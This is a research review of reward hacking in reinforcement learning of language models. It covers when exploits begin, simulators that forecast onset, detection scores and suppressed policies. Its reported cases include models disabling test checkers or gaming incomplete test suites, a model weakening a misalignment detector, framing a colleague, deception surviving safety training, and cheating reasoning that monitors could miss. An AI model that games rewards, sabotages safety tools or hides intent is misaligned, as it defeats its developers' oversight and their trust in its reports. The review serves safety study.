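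Unlike with the planted words, a higher starting rate did not always lead to an earlier onset in the runs by Deng and colleagues. Runs from the same starting policy also had very different onsets when the team changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem or the learning rate. Onsets also varied by chance. For each of eight recipes, the team split ten runs into two sets of five, and the median onsets of the two sets differed by 24% on average.

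The memorization loophole may help explain why starting rates mislead. Among early programs that passed only the printed examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and clear cases of memorized answers were much rarer, yet memorized answers came to dominate. One plausible reason is that a bug matching the examples by chance helps on only one problem, while memorizing works on any problem that prints its examples.

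How soon a model starts exploiting a loophole can also depend on the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a language model as judge and secretly added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The bonus for certain words led to hacking at step 116 on instruction-following tasks but not until step 460 on health questions.

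The team compared the odds of the feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. For the bonus words, the ratio of these odds was 1.09 on the instruction tasks and 0.57 on the health questions. If a feature is more common in successful answers, the ordinary task reward reinforces it before the bonus has much effect. In the six settings where hacking appeared, it began between steps 68 and 478, mostly earlier where the ratio was higher, but with only six data points this pattern is suggestive at best. Hacking never appeared in two other settings. The team attributes this to the rarity of the features there but has not tested that explanation.

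### Simulating a run before starting it

Since so many things move the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that takes the whole training recipe as its input. It leaves out the neural network and keeps three probabilities for each problem: that a rollout is correct, that it hacks, and that it does neither. A simulated run works like this:

1. Before any training, the real model attempts each problem 1,024 times (256 for the memorization loophole). The shares of the three outcomes become the starting probabilities.
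2. At each step, the recipe determines which problems come up and how many rollouts each one gets. The simulator draws the outcome of each rollout at random from that problem's current probabilities.
3. Each correct or hacking rollout gets an advantage relative to its group, as in GRPO.
4. These outcomes raise or lower the log-odds of correct solutions and of hacks on every problem, including problems that were not in the batch.
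5. The simulator converts the new log-odds back into probabilities and starts the next step.

For each problem and behavior, let $\Delta_t$ be the total shift in log-odds since training began. Apart from some smoothing over recent steps, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate, $b_t$ is the new push from the current batch, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the shift so far.

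Suppose the model fails a problem 60% of the time, solves it 39% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. If hacks on other problems raise the log-odds of hacking this one by 2, the model will hack it about 7% of the time. An increase of 4 raises that to 36%, and an increase of 6 raises it to 80%. This can happen even if the model hasn't attempted this problem again.

The 992 problems and two behaviors form 1,984 problem-behavior pairs. Each pair could affect any other, which makes nearly four million possible effects, far too many to estimate separately from a few runs. The simulator instead gives each pair two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other pairs and one for how it responds to them. It calculates the effect of one pair on another by multiplying the first pair's influence list by the second pair's response list, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

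*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this kind of spreading more directly. When prompts share one model, training on prompts where a hack works raises the hack's probability, and training on prompts where it fails lowers it. Hacking rose with the share of prompts where the hack worked, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, using 100 simulated runs for each. For comparison, they also predicted the median onset of five real runs from five others with the same recipe.

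| Recipe | Simulator's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13% | 17% |
| Random order, second version | 14% | 28% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 8% | 27% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18% | 45% |
| Easy problems first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19% | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8% | 22% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

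The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the real runs (1 would be a perfect ranking).

The zeros in the first row probably mean that no run at the lower learning rate reached onset, so the last step was recorded for all of them. That makes the row easy to predict. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A simulation can predict real runs better than other real runs do because the median of five runs is noisy. The medians of the two sets of five differ by 23.5%, so a forecast equal to the median of all ten runs would still miss each set's median by about half that. The simulation's error of 11.3% is therefore close to the smallest this test could show.

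The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model, not counting the attempts before training. The forecasts require runs on the same pool of problems, and someone must already have labeled the hacks in those runs. The simulator also needs an assumed small starting probability for any problem that showed no hacks in its 1,024 attempts.

### Changing the order of the problems

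Simulated runs take so little compute that a developer can compare many orders of the same problems. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand to delay hacking and picked four that looked promising in simulation. They then tested these in real runs, along with four ordinary orders: random, easy first, hack-prone first and hack-prone last. Hacking began 96.6% later on average in the four chosen orders. Across all eight, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

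It is hard to say how much the simulator contributed to the delay, because the designers were already trying to postpone hacking. Running some of the orders that did poorly in simulation would help separate the simulator's effect from the designers' own.

The delay lets a developer train longer before having to stop, but the benefit was modest here. The share of rollouts that were correct without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. For example, that would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 31.4%.

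The onset of hacking came earlier with the easy-first order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come late in training, and correct solutions to them are scarce and compete only weakly with hacks. The advantages calculated above fit this explanation, since a lone hack's advantage is about four times as large when the rest of its group fails as when the group includes eight honest solutions. Similarly, the phrases that fooled the judge in Lyu and colleagues' work spread only on hard problems.

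Easier problems can help a model learn skills it would otherwise never be rewarded for, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding task. But in a flawed environment, starting with easier problems may also lead the model to hack earlier.

### Wider sampling finds exploits too

Onset also tended to come earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. For the exploit that starts in 0.09% of attempts, the first step has about a 21% chance of containing it with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, and about a 60% chance with 64 attempts at each.

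Part of this effect comes from measuring onset in steps, because a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many rollouts in total. If hacking began at step 50 instead of step 100, it would take half as many steps but twice as many rollouts. In the key-and-hammer puzzle experiments, which kept the total number of rollouts fixed, larger groups made the rare action harder to learn.

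More sampling is also a standard remedy for exploration collapse, since it gives rare correct solutions a chance to earn reward. But it gives exploits the same chance, and it may well help them more, because an exploit that works on many problems has far more chances to appear than a method that solves only one.

In a run of about 200 steps, each of the 992 problems comes up roughly three times. If a correct method has a probability of 0.09% on one particular problem, it has about a 4% chance of ever appearing with 16 rollouts each time, and about a 17% chance with 64. Across all problems, the general exploit would be expected to appear about 46 times with 16 rollouts and 184 times with 64, even if training did not make it more common.

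So a developer judging an exploration method needs to check how the new behaviors it finds earned their reward, as well as how many there are.

### When models don't find the loophole

Researchers had trouble getting models to hack at all in other coding experiments. In the Countdown-Code experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack through RL alone. The other six improved at the real task.

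The fine-tuning data that led most of those six to hack came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The team kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers often do, so about 190 examples of cheating remained among the 15,599 (1.2%). Hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% during RL in the larger Qwen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

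In a control run with Qwen2.5-7B, the team removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and then ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any condition. With the small number of cheating examples left in, the model cheated almost constantly.

The share of cheating examples also mattered. The team fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Hacking began latest in the 5% runs, but even with those 100 cheating examples, Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time. On the larger set, it had stayed below 20% after seeing nearly twice as many cheating examples, perhaps because that set also contained far more honest ones.

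Fine-tuning also influenced which exploit each model came to use. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on demonstrations, almost always disabled the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained with RL alone, left the checker in place and changed the problem so that its wrong answer became correct. Both models could have used either exploit, so each seems to have settled on the one it was likely to try early in training, as the models in *Echo Chamber* settled on one solution format.

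EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on a harder testbed of about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. It tried many variations of RL, but the models barely learned to hack unless prompted to. In the example run it published, the measure of hacking rose a fifth as fast as the reward. That measure overstated hacking, because some buggy programs passed the weaker tests without using an exploit.

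To find out why, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Qwen could exploit new problems but seldom did so unasked, and EleutherAI suspects this also slowed its learning in RL.

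Model family can't be the whole explanation, because smaller Qwen 3 models hacked readily in the LeetCode runs. Those runs had one loophole that worked on every problem. If EleutherAI's 26 exploits had been spread evenly, each would have worked on about 4% of the problems, and success with one would have done little to reinforce the others unless the model generalized. The dependence on shared loopholes in *Wrong the Same Way* also suggests that this difference matters, although nobody has run the two setups with the same model and recipe.

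### Looking for hacking before it appears

Simple counting says little about an exploit that is still too rare to sample. In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate such small probabilities by giving the model a push toward the exploit and then correcting for the push. It fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and used the opening words of that copy's reasoning to start the original model's answers. The estimate is the average of

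$$E\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $y$ is the opening, $q(y)$ and $p(y)$ are its probabilities under the copy and the original model, and $E$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be an exploit and 0 otherwise. If the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the copy to write an opening, an exploit that follows from it counts as only 0.0001.

EleutherAI followed the model through fine-tuning on a different set of exploits, which took less compute and was more predictable than RL. The method failed to measure absolute risk. At the first checkpoint, it estimated a probability of 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. At the last checkpoint, it estimated an impossible probability of 1.1, while the measured rate was 61%.

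The trend in the estimates was more useful. Its slope over the first few checkpoints correctly separated six cases in which an exploit later passed 10% from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had not trained on exploits at all. Only the other two tested whether the slope can distinguish exploits that will spread from those that won't within a single model, which is what a developer watching an RL run needs to do.

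The estimates were low because the borrowed openings contained reasoning about exploiting the problem, while most early exploits arose without such reasoning. The reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 35 of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, but in only 32 of 192 by checkpoint 44. Exploits seemed to shift from accidental to deliberate. If RL follows the same course, a monitor that searches the reasoning for an intention to cheat could miss the period when the exploit first earns reward.

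### Larger models and unknown loopholes

The timing results are strongest for the narrow case of Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, thinking turned off, and a loophole that the researchers had built and could detect. Larger models also appear to find exploits without demonstrations. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model, on varied coding environments with a curriculum that encouraged exploration, and both models learned to hack through RL alone.

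The designers of one of these environments varied its tests so that, as far as they knew, no single exploit would work everywhere, but both models found one that did. It had not become dominant when training ended, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run. A forecast based on known exploits would have missed it. Kimi never found an exploit in one set of software-repair tasks, so a model's size alone doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

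Commercial training has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during a month-long freeze in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of its production RL environments for issues that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configurations. That spring, such flaws had been appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them.

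In February, Anthropic had already caught one case in the middle of a run. Its model Mythos Preview was addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, and changed the environments before resuming. A late onset is valuable because more of the training comes before it and can be kept.

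## Behaviors that disappear and return when the reward changes

Returning to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did, discards all the training since then. A developer could instead correct the reward and continue training from the current weights. Whether that repairs the model depends on what happened to the behaviors it no longer shows. Researchers have studied this by changing the reward partway through a run.

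### Correcting the reward after a model has learned to hack

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. A complete test suite, not used in the reward, measured real success. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and less than 10% on the complete one.

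Real success peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed test suite climbed to 86%. The team dated the onset of hacking to when it reached 25% of attempts, near step 164. It later approached 65%.

To look for earlier signs, Beigi and colleagues showed every checkpoint the same set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4. It rose above 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before onset.

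The length of that lead depends on the two thresholds, but the score also predicted hacking independently of them. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts, those with high PRIME scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with about 5% for those with low scores.

A high score shows that the model can explain a hack when asked, not that it planned one. The model is also told in the questions that an evaluator may be limited. In one comparison, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest of the models tested, at 82%, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Still, asking directly revealed more than reading the model's reasoning, where about a third of the explanations of exploits never appeared. When reasoning about the fixed set of hacks, the model admitted 11% of the time at step 40 that the output was wrong, and 74% of the time at step 200. EleutherAI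 saw a similar shift from accidental to deliberate exploits during fine-tuning.

At about step 180, 40% of attempts were hacks and the PRIME score was 74%. Beigi and colleagues then copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards, without telling the model about the change.

- **Honest reward.** The complete suite now set the reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and the share of fully correct solutions recovered toward 49%. The PRIME score stayed above 70%.
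- **Honest reward, then the flawed one again.** After 80 steps of honest reward, the team brought back the original flawed suite. Hacking rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.
- **Two of the three loopholes closed.** The model moved to the remaining loophole. After 60 steps, hacks of that one kind made up between 49% and 61% of attempts, depending on which loophole was left. That is more than all hacking combined at the time of the switch.
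- **Random reward.** Each attempt earned a random number between 0 and 1. Hacking fell to between 4% and 7%, and the PRIME score dropped to about 15% over 70 steps, roughly the level of an honest model.

The model could therefore still return to honest programming after hacking had begun to take over. But the team switched rewards while hacking was still rising, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would have recovered from the 65% level.

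The honest reward made hacking less frequent but did not eliminate it. If 3% of attempts are hacks, about 22% of groups of eight contain at least one, so there were still plenty of hacks for the flawed reward to reinforce when it returned.

Beigi and colleagues connect the fast rebound to the PRIME score, which had hardly changed. They found a more direct link when they removed the directions in the network's activations that corresponded to the three kinds of answer. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. However, ordinary failures rose.

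The comparison between 22 and 164 steps probably overstates how much the model retained. Most of the original 164 steps passed before hacking began to rise, and according to the paper, it rose over the last sixty steps of the run. If that run ended near step 200, the last checkpoint the team analyzed, the rise began around step 140 and took about 24 steps to reach 25%. By this estimate, hacking spread about as fast both times, and the earlier hacking mainly raised the starting point for the second rise.

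A better test would train one model with the honest reward for all 260 steps and then switch it to the flawed reward. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of the speed came from having hacked before and how much from more training in programming.

Training on the random reward comes closest to erasing the exploit, but Beigi and colleagues don't report training that copy of the model on the flawed reward again. The random reward may also have made the model worse at answering questions in general, which would lower its PRIME score without removing any knowledge of exploits.

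The timing of the PRIME score matters to a developer who restarts a run from an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint from step 150 would have looked mostly honest, but it was already close to hacking. If the developer had found only two of the three loopholes by then, the model would probably have gone on to use the third.

### Hacking that returns under the same reward

Hacking can also fade and return when nobody changes the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that first try to hack, then solve problems honestly, then go back to hacking. The researchers suspected that the models went back to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways.

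When the problems were made easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. Both models returned to hacking sooner when fewer correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10.

The second test is stronger because the problems stayed the same and only the amount of reinforcement for honest work changed. Its result also fits how GRPO calculates advantages, since a lone hack gets a much larger advantage when the rest of its group fails. A period of honest work during training is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped hacking for good, because harder problems later in the run could bring the exploit back.

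In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute report that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. They saw this in several long runs and have no explanation for it. It may be a fault in the training process, since a model that earns almost no reward has lost other abilities along with its exploits.

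### Alice and Bob

In the coding runs, the hacks and the honest solutions competed on the same problems. RL can also suppress a good behavior on tasks that never appear in training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model to show this.

Each multiple-choice science question began with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Through supervised fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B Instruct learned two ways of responding. As "Alice", it answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The 1,500 fine-tuning examples were split evenly between the two, and the model learned to choose each name about half the time.

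The team then ran RL on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. Bob refuses these questions and earns no reward, so RL selected Alice. Accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%. On label B, where Alice refuses, it fell from 40% to 0%, although the questions were identical. Training on label B instead selected Bob and had the opposite effect.

The team repeated the experiment with other models and other ways of distinguishing the two policies:

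| Version | Accuracy on the trained tasks | Accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two different sets of questions, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| English or Chinese reasoning, no names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

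The version without labels matters most for real training, because developers don't usually mark their tasks with a letter. In that version, Alice answered science questions and refused questions from a reading test, and Bob did the reverse. The model could tell the tasks apart by their content, and RL on the reading questions reduced accuracy on the science questions to zero.

In a larger version, the model had twenty policies and six labels, and each policy answered questions with three of the labels. RL on labels A, D and F selected the only policy that answered all three. Accuracy on those labels rose to about 60%, and accuracy on the other three fell to zero.

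#### What remains of Bob

After RL, the model had stopped answering the questions when they had label B, but it still had the knowledge to answer them. It answered 63% of the same questions correctly when they had label A, close to the 65% that Gemma scored before any of this training.

It is less certain that Bob survived RL as a separate way of responding. Barzdukas and colleagues tested the two names after supervised fine-tuning but before RL, by writing the start of the model's reply. When the reply began with "I am Bob", the model answered questions labeled B and refused those labeled A, and with "I am Alice" it did the opposite. This shows that both policies existed when RL began, and the team infers that RL only changed which one the model used.

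Other results support that inference. In the version without labels, the model scored 34.3% on the reading questions when the team prompted it as Bob before RL, and it got the same score after RL without any prompting. RL therefore seems to have made Bob more common without making Bob any better, as would happen if RL only changed how often the model used each fixed policy.

In the version with two reasoning languages, after RL had selected Chinese reasoning, the model still reasoned in English on about 5% of the other tasks and answered about 11% of them correctly. This suggests that some of the English policy remained, although both figures are very uncertain.

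Bob's answers are therefore suppressed. The missing test is to begin the trained model's reply with "I am Bob" on a question labeled B. A correct answer would show that RL had not erased the policy. If the model refused, the next step would be a short round of RL on label B to see whether it could still recover the answers.

#### Training on one year after another

Another version of the experiment changed the training tasks partway through. Barzdukas and colleagues replaced the letters with years and taught the model three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data, respectively. The team then ran RL on questions labeled 2025, followed by questions labeled 2026.

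| Stage | Most common policy | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Answers up to 2024 | 78% |
| After RL on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% |
| After RL on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% |

The policy that stops at 2025 and the one that stops at 2026 earn the same reward on questions labeled 2025. The one that started out more common became dominant in the first round, as the amplification proof for equal rewards predicts. In the three-action model with starting shares of 15%, 5% and 80%, the 2026 policy would still have a share of about 7% when the 2025 policy reaches 81%. At that share, it would appear in about 44% of groups of eight, so the second round could easily reinforce it.

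The first round held back the 2026 policy but left it reachable, and one change in the training tasks made it dominant. Continuing the failed puzzle runs also recovered a rare action, although the reward in those runs stayed the same.

Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 was zero at every stage because none of the policies answered them. If the team had trained on 2027 next, almost every attempt would have been an unrewarded refusal, leaving RL few correct answers to reinforce. This version did not include that third round, which would show whether the model could occasionally break the pattern it had learned and answer 2027 questions, or whether RL could not reach that behavior.

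Barzdukas and colleagues designed this version to illustrate a weakness in keeping a model up to date with recent tasks. A deceptive model might behave well on any task it believes comes from before its training cutoff. Each update could move the cutoff forward without changing how the model behaves on tasks after the cutoff. The experiment reproduces this pattern only because the team taught it to the model, so it doesn't show how often such policies arise in ordinary training.

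### Safety training after reward hacking

A developer may also respond to hacking with safety training. The best-known test is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about reward hacks, in prompts or training documents, and then ran RL on coding tasks the models could cheat on. Models that learned to hack also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. One model, asked to help write code for the safety study itself, produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

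According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic then tried RL from human feedback, after which the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming.

The Alice and Bob experiment suggests one way this could happen. If most of the safety training consisted of conversations, a policy that behaved well everywhere and one that behaved well only in chat would earn the same reward. Training would not favor the first, and if the second was already more common, it could become even more common.

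The safety training suppressed misconduct in chat, while safer conduct in programming remained suppressed. Showing that the model could not reach safer conduct in programming would require adding programming tasks to the safety training and finding that the misconduct continued. Researchers could conclude that the chat training had erased anything only if they restored the flawed reward and the misconduct did not return quickly.

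*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also lists deception about goals and strategic refusal to cooperate among the problems that can survive later safety training. A behavior that survives one round of training may still be removable, though. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to hack, says that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large RL runs and will probably get harder to eliminate as models improve. The checkpoint that model started from never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, so the hacking is a plausible cause of the attacks the model carried out later.

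#### The replication with open models

Golechha and colleagues repeated the first part of Anthropic's experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most runs. When the only information about the exploits came from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

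The wider misalignment was less consistent. In the four document-trained Olmo runs, the average rate across six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time, and another run 39%.

To separate the effect of hacking from that of RL itself, the team trained control models the same way but with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for the smaller Olmo model was less clear, partly because its control had also become somewhat more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the documents alone had raised misalignment before any RL, which Anthropic had not found in its own models. Some of the misconduct may therefore come from training on documents about hacks and not from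 rewards for hacking.

The replication also tested inoculation prompts, which Anthropic had used to stop hacking from spreading into other misconduct. During training, the model is told that hacking is acceptable, so that hacking isn't disobedience. The model learned to hack with all six prompts tested, and learned fastest when asked to hack. Misalignment on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts, so the method worked less clearly than it had for Anthropic.

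Golechha and colleagues did not add safety training after the hacking, so they did not test whether it would repair the model's behavior in chat but fail elsewhere. They have released their models and environments, so other researchers could add that stage.

### Training for good behavior in general

OpenAI's results are more encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They compared this model with one trained on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of compute.

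The trait-trained model improved on 44 of 53 tests outside its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Another model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests used to compare the two models, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. The gains therefore came from what the reward favored and not just from the topics of the conversations.

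The trait-trained model also refused more often than the other model, in 23.9% of cases versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain the improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only prompts that both models had answered.

The result most relevant to repair came from a model whose trait data covered only health. On programming tasks designed to encourage hacking, it scored 40% for avoiding hacks, compared with 14% for the model without trait data. Good conduct learned in conversations had spread to programming, which Anthropic's safety training had failed to achieve.

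The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Anthropic was trying to repair a model that had learned to hack and to misbehave more broadly, while OpenAI mixed its trait data into an ordinary RL run. OpenAI's model also scored far from perfect on the hacking test. Nobody has yet tried both approaches on the same starting model.

#### How well the good behavior lasts

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behavior. When they told the models to act as a bad source of medical advice, the average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the model without trait data and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the trait-trained model. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that asked for careful medical advice, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

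They then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model before RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

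Bad medical advice remained easy to teach, but teaching it led to much less misconduct of other kinds. In this case, persistence helps safety. The broader misconduct was harder to bring out with this amount of fine-tuning, but the results don't show that the trait training had erased it.

They also don't show that the trait data was responsible. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model had not gone through any RL, so ordinary RL might make a model's existing conduct harder to change whether or not it rewards good traits. Fine-tuning a model that had received the same amount of ordinary RL would separate the two explanations. If ordinary RL is the cause, it might also entrench bad conduct, and the team warns against locking in harmful personas.

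Fine-tuning on bad advice also differs from training with a reward that reinforces cheating. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the honest reward seemed to work well until the flawed one returned. OpenAI's method has not yet been tested this way, which would require training a model to hack, adding the trait data, and then reopening the loophole.

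## Attempts to keep alternatives alive during training

It is hard to confirm that a lost behavior has come back, so most work on exploration collapse tries to prevent the loss. The usual approach is to monitor entropy and counteract any drop. Five versions of a search agent in Verma's book show how difficult it is to choose how strong the correction should be.

### A search agent that collapsed and then overshot

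The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Version 1 had no entropy control, and its token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats in 250 steps, or from about 1.21 effective choices per token to 1.07. The rollouts in each group grew similar, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled.

Version 2 added an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for being uncertain. The bonus was too strong, and the agent's output turned into noise. Version 3 used a smaller bonus and also failed, but the book's two accounts differ on whether the collapse returned or entropy exploded more slowly. Version 4 instead used a looser upper clip, which lets the probability of a successful token rise further in one update. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

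Version 5 kept the looser clip and added Clip-Cov, which leaves a small share of tokens out of the update, about 2 in 10,000 in this run. Entropy's swings shrank, and it then drifted from 0.73 to 0.64 nats by step 750. Verma calls this a healthy range, but it is more than three times version 1's starting value, so version 5 ended with a much wider spread of choices than the original. Version 5 also used a reward that counted good search behavior only when the answer was correct, so Clip-Cov may not fully explain the result.

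It's hard to tell whether the extra entropy made the agent better. At step 750, version 5 scored 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but the test had only about 36 questions. It answered 24 correctly, two more than at step 500. In two evaluations with 500 questions, version 5 scored 44.0% and 55.6%. Entropy also stayed up in a run without Clip-Cov, while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

The entropy of Verma's 14-billion-parameter coding agent fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Clip-Cov and a KL penalty allowed the second version to continue training. The sixth version trained stably for 146 steps but wasn't learning, which Verma blames on tasks that were too hard for a model of this size. Clip-Cov kept the policy sampling varied attempts, but the agent could learn from them only if some succeeded.

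### Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse

*Long-MDR* describes a rescue for runs that have already collapsed. Its 9-billion-parameter agent researches questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 tool turns per question. During training, a program tracks moving averages of the policy's entropy, $\bar H$, and of its answer score, $\bar a$. It compares their values at update $u$ with those from $w$ updates earlier and looks for

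$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

The first condition is met when entropy has dropped sharply, and the second when the score has barely changed. If both hold for several checks in a row, the program reports a collapse. The score leaves out the small bonuses and penalties for search behavior, because changes in those could hide a plateau in answer quality.

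After detecting a collapse, the researchers restored the weights and optimizer state from step 20, raised the entropy bonus coefficient to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$. Entropy eventually recovered, and validation accuracy rose above that of the original run. At step 25, the resumed agent scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark that requires browsing and interpreting images.

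The agent had 75 turns per question in that evaluation. With 50 turns, it scored 35.7% on the same benchmark, so the larger budget may explain part of the improvement. That score was still the best among the agents with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the comparison. But the agent's training also included a teacher model and a gradually increasing turn limit, so the ranking is weak evidence that the rescue itself helped.

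#### Why an earlier checkpoint can help

An earlier checkpoint still samples behaviors that the collapsed model almost never tries. *Long-MDR* draws 512 rollouts per step. A useful search strategy with a 1% probability at step 20 would appear about five times per step. If its probability fell to 0.001% after the collapse, it would appear about once in 195 steps. Sampling took about 25 minutes per step late in this run, so the collapsed model would need more than three days to produce one example.

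An entropy bonus can't easily make up for this. For a token with probability $\pi_k$, the bonus changes the logit in proportion to

$$-\beta\,\pi_k(\ln \pi_k + H)$$

where $\beta$ is the bonus's strength. The change is positive for tokens with probability below $e^{-H}$ and negative for those above it, but the factor $\pi_k$ makes it very small for tokens that have nearly vanished. At an entropy of 0.05 nats, the bonus pushes a 1% token up about 400 times as hard as a 0.001% token. It therefore works much better before the collapse than after.

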